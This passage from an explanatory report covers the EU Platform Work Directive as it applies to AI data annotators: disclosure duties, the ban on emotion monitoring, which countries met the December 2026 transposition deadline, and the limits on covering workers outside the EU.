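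The directive's disclosure rules could provide some of the information researchers lack. Platforms must tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work for them and which intermediaries they use, and must give average hours and income on request, but they don't have to publish any of it. They must also provide private channels for workers to contact each other, which could help annotators share what they have noticed about a fault in a model.

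Platforms may not use automated monitoring to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer that state from other data, which complicates the study of distress. A supplier in the EU therefore couldn't use software to guess from a rater's typing whether she was upset. This rule shouldn't affect the audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, because the audit examines models' answers, and it doesn't seem to stop independent researchers from surveying volunteers.

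EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that covered part of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

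Even full compliance would leave out many of the annotators with the worst conditions, because the directive covers only work done inside the EU. It could help a doctor in Lisbon who grades medical answers through an American platform, but not a labeller in Nairobi, even if her labels trained a chatbot that Europeans use. The ILO treaty could reach her if Kenya ratified it, but under the treaty the law of the country where the work takes place should preferably govern her terms, so she would still depend on what Kenya chose to enact and enforce.
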